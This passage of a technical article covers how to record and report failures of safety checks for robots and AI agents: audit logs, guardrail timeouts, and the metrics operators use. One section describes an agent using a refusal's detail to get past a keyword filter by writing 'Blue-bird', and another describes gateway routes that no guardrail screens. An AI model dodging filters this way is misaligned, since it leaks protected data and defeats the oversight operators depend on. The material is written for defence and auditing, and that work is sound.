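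A count of violations needs a tolerance. In Autenrieb and colleagues' benchmark, the largest violation among the accepted answers was about 6 trillionths, which is consistent with rounding. Counting every value above zero would add thousands of these tiny values and make the real violations hard to find.

### A minimal record

The table shows a short record filled in for two invented cases. In one, the nurse steps in front of the hospital cart, which has a control cycle of 100 milliseconds. In the other, a guardrail times out while checking a coding agent's command.

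| Field | Infeasible control step | Guardrail timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Hold speed at 2 m/s | Delete the folder "old-reports" |
| Action sent | Brake at 1 m/s² | None |
| Constraint broken | Stop before the nearest obstacle | Unknown; deletion policy not evaluated |
| Residual | 1.5 m predicted, 1.6 m measured | Unknown |
| Solver or classifier status | Infeasible, confirmed by a direct test | Timeout, no verdict |
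| Time used and allowed | 0.2 ms of 100 ms | 20 s of 20 s |
| Attempts | 1 | 2, of 10 s each |
| Fallback | Full braking | Block, then continue with read-only work |
| Who was told | Fleet operator, at once | Agent, at once; user, at the end of the task |

The cart's measured residual is larger because the brakes took 0.05 seconds to respond, during which the cart rolled another 0.1 metres.

"Unknown" is the most important entry in the last column, because a database that stored it as zero would count the timeout as a perfectly safe action. Cloudflare's older proxy had a similar flaw, using a score of zero to mean "no score". *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a better practice in Oathpost, a system that approves or denies AI agents' tool calls. If Oathpost can't read the counters that a rule needs and the agent's settings let it decide anyway, it records the rule as "not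 evaluated" rather than passed.

Each record also needs a timestamp, an identifier and the versions of the rules and software in use. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes one record per decision, listing the policy clauses that produced the decision. The record also includes identifiers that link it to the original request and to the records of any other agents and tools involved.

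Successful corrections are also worth recording. *LabGuard* (2026), a guard for laboratory robots, logs every intervention as well as every violation. Liu and colleagues' results suggest why this helps. Their filter changed 8.45 percent of the operator's commands when the robot stood in one place and 26.78 percent when it stood closer to the wall. The robot never operated the wrong switch from either place, so a log of accidents alone would not have shown how many more commands the filter changed when the robot was closer to the wall.

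### Keeping the record complete

Many audit logs use a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint calculated from the one before. Changing an old entry breaks the later links, but if a crash destroys the newest entries, the remaining chain is still valid. Shaw gives the example of an agent that refunds $450 just before the database crashes. The refund has gone through, but the log still passes verification and does not show who approved the refund or that an entry is missing.

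Oathpost avoids this by saving each decision before it answers, and it returns an error if it can't save the decision. Shaw tested it in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, broken network connections and full disks. In 155,946 requests, Oathpost never returned a decision that was missing from the log. Shaw then changed a database setting so that the database confirmed entries before writing them to disk. In five runs, crashes destroyed 7 decisions that clients had already received, but every chain still passed verification.

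The log needs a separate entry for each action that ran, because even a complete record of decisions doesn't show which actions were carried out. In the main test, Oathpost recorded 287 decisions for requests that never received an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. Anyone who read each "allow" as an action performed could list actions that never happened. When Oathpost's settings let a call run without a decision, the client first saves a "gap marker" to disk, which later shows that the call had no decision.

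Saving the record before acting used about 45 percent of the server's time per decision at low load. On Shaw's laptop, one customer could make a median of only 58.5 decisions a second before delays became too long. Slow record-keeping could therefore cause the timeouts it is supposed to record. Saving first may be acceptable for refunds, but a cart should always brake before it saves the record, even though a crash might then destroy the last few entries.

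A log can't show an event that nobody recorded, so Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends comparing the agent's log with a record that the agent doesn't write. For emails, this could be the mail server's list of deliveries. If the server delivered 1,000 emails and the guardrail's log has verdicts for 990, then each of the other ten either went out unchecked or had its record lost.

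The law is less specific. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically for as long as they exist. As Zhao notes, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, such as "a person approves every email". The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It covers keeping records, not telling a regulator that a safeguard failed. California does require reports of immobilised driverless cars, but a failed check that leaves the car moving would not trigger that requirement.

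### What each reader needs

The report to the acting system should mainly indicate whether a retry can help. Oathpost's client library retries up to twice if it fails to reach the service or receives a server error. It does not retry if it times out after sending the request, because the service may already have recorded a decision. Reporting only "timeout" would not distinguish these cases.

Users need to know whether anyone or anything checked the output, and for what. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that "verified" should never stand alone. The label should identify the checker, the evidence and how independent the checker is of the system that did the work. "Scanned for personal data, not checked for accuracy" is more useful than a green tick. A person controlling a machine most needs to know the current state. The panel in Liu and colleagues' headset shows whether the filter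 is passing commands unchanged, correcting them or waiting, so an operator can tell whether the arm is being held deliberately or is broken.

Operators need to see how the rates change over time, because a daily average can hide a short burst of violations. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses the highest violation rate in any 1,000 consecutive steps. For example, if a robot takes 100,000 steps in a day and breaks a rule on 500 of them, the daily rate is 0.5 percent, but the peak rate is 50 percent if all 500 occur within the same 1,000 steps.

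The rates should also separate outages from real refusals. AISIX is a gateway that relays a company's requests to AI models and applies guardrails to them. According to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, when a guardrail fails closed, AISIX's metrics label the failed check "blocked", just as they label a forbidden request. A second label gives the cause of the failure, but an operator who watches only the first could mistake an outage for a wave of attacks.

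An investigator needs the full sequence of events. "The car pulled over after a collision" would be an accurate summary of the Cruise crash, but it would leave out that the system misidentified the side of impact and misplaced the lane edge, which explains why the car pulled over. *StepSafe* (2026), a monitor for AI agents, attaches to each verdict the earliest record that supports it, which gives an investigator a place to start. The sequence need not include all the content, since copying blocked passwords into a log creates a new leak. Someone affected by an action needs to know only what the system did to them, on what basis, who is responsible and how to seek a remedy.

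### When a detailed reason helps too much

When AISIX blocks an agent's call to an outside tool, the agent receives the refusal as ordinary tool output so that it "can adapt". This helps if the agent left out a date, but it can also help the agent get around a filter. Suppose a keyword filter protects a secret project called Bluebird. If the refusal names the forbidden word, the agent might write "Blue-bird" instead, which would pass the filter and leak the secret outside the company.

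The risk is greatest when a check only approximates what the designer cares about. With an exact word limit, passing the check is the whole aim, so a full explanation does no harm. With a keyword filter, it would be safer to tell the agent that the message contains confidential information, which it should remove or ask the user about, and to record the matched word only in the operator's log. Vaguer reasons will slow some honest repairs.

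A second checker, whose reasons the agent never receives, can help measure whether explaining refusals teaches the agent to get past the filter. The operator could run it on a sample of messages that passed at the first attempt and a sample that passed after a refusal. A much higher rejection rate in the second sample may mean the explanations are having this effect, although harder requests could also account for some of the difference.

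### Routes that nobody screens

AISIX's guardrails don't apply to its file routes. A user can upload a document containing text that the gateway would block in a chat message, and the gateway will pass the document on unchanged. Setting the guardrail to fail closed makes no difference, because there is no check to fail.

AISIX's usage records have a field for the reason a guardrail let something through unchecked, such as a timeout. For a file transfer, this field and the others that describe guardrail activity are empty. API7 warns that an empty guardrail section does not confirm coverage, but an operator who hasn't read the manual could easily take it to mean that nothing went wrong.

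Ordinary configuration changes can also cause gaps. If a company puts several models in a group, a guardrail attached to one of them doesn't run when a request is addressed to the group. Deleting a guardrail's last attachment turns it off everywhere, with a single warning in the gateway's log. In one upgrade, a "fail open" setting that had done nothing for keyword filters took effect. Filters with that setting stopped refusing content that the gateway could not read, although nobody had changed them.

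A better design would put an explicit entry in every record, such as "screened by: none". Until a product does this, operators can test each route by sending a harmless file or message that contains a forbidden phrase. If it arrives, nothing on that route is blocking the phrase. Repeating the test after each upgrade would catch changes like the one to the keyword filters.

### Measures worth tracking

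Calculating the share of actions that went unchecked requires a count of all actions from a source outside the guardrail. Suppose a gateway carries 10,000 requests, of which 400 are unscreened file transfers and 48 others pass because a check timed out. If the field for bypass reasons records only the 48 timeouts, the unchecked share calculated from it would be 0.48 percent instead of the correct 4.48 percent.

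For actions that a system could check, operators should track the share sent with a violation remaining and the largest remaining violation of each constraint. They need both figures because a robot has become more dangerous if the share falls from 2 to 1 percent while the worst intrusion into a person's space grows from 1 centimetre to half a metre.

A report should give both the total time spent in fallback and the longest single period, because the median can be short even when one period is very long. When Liu and colleagues' robot held its arm still, the median hold was no longer than two control cycles, but one hold lasted more than a minute.

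The most valuable measure is probably how often harm follows each kind of failure, counted separately for infeasible problems, missed deadlines, numerical errors, missing verdicts and exhausted retries. This gives an estimate of p, the chance of harm used to decide whether blocking is worthwhile. Operators can often run the check later on actions that went ahead unchecked. If a late check of the 48 requests found 2 harmful ones, p would be about 4 percent. If it found none, p could still be as high as about 6 percent, because 48 cases are too few to rule that out. Blocked actions cause no harm to count, so a person would have to review a sample to estimate how many were harmless.
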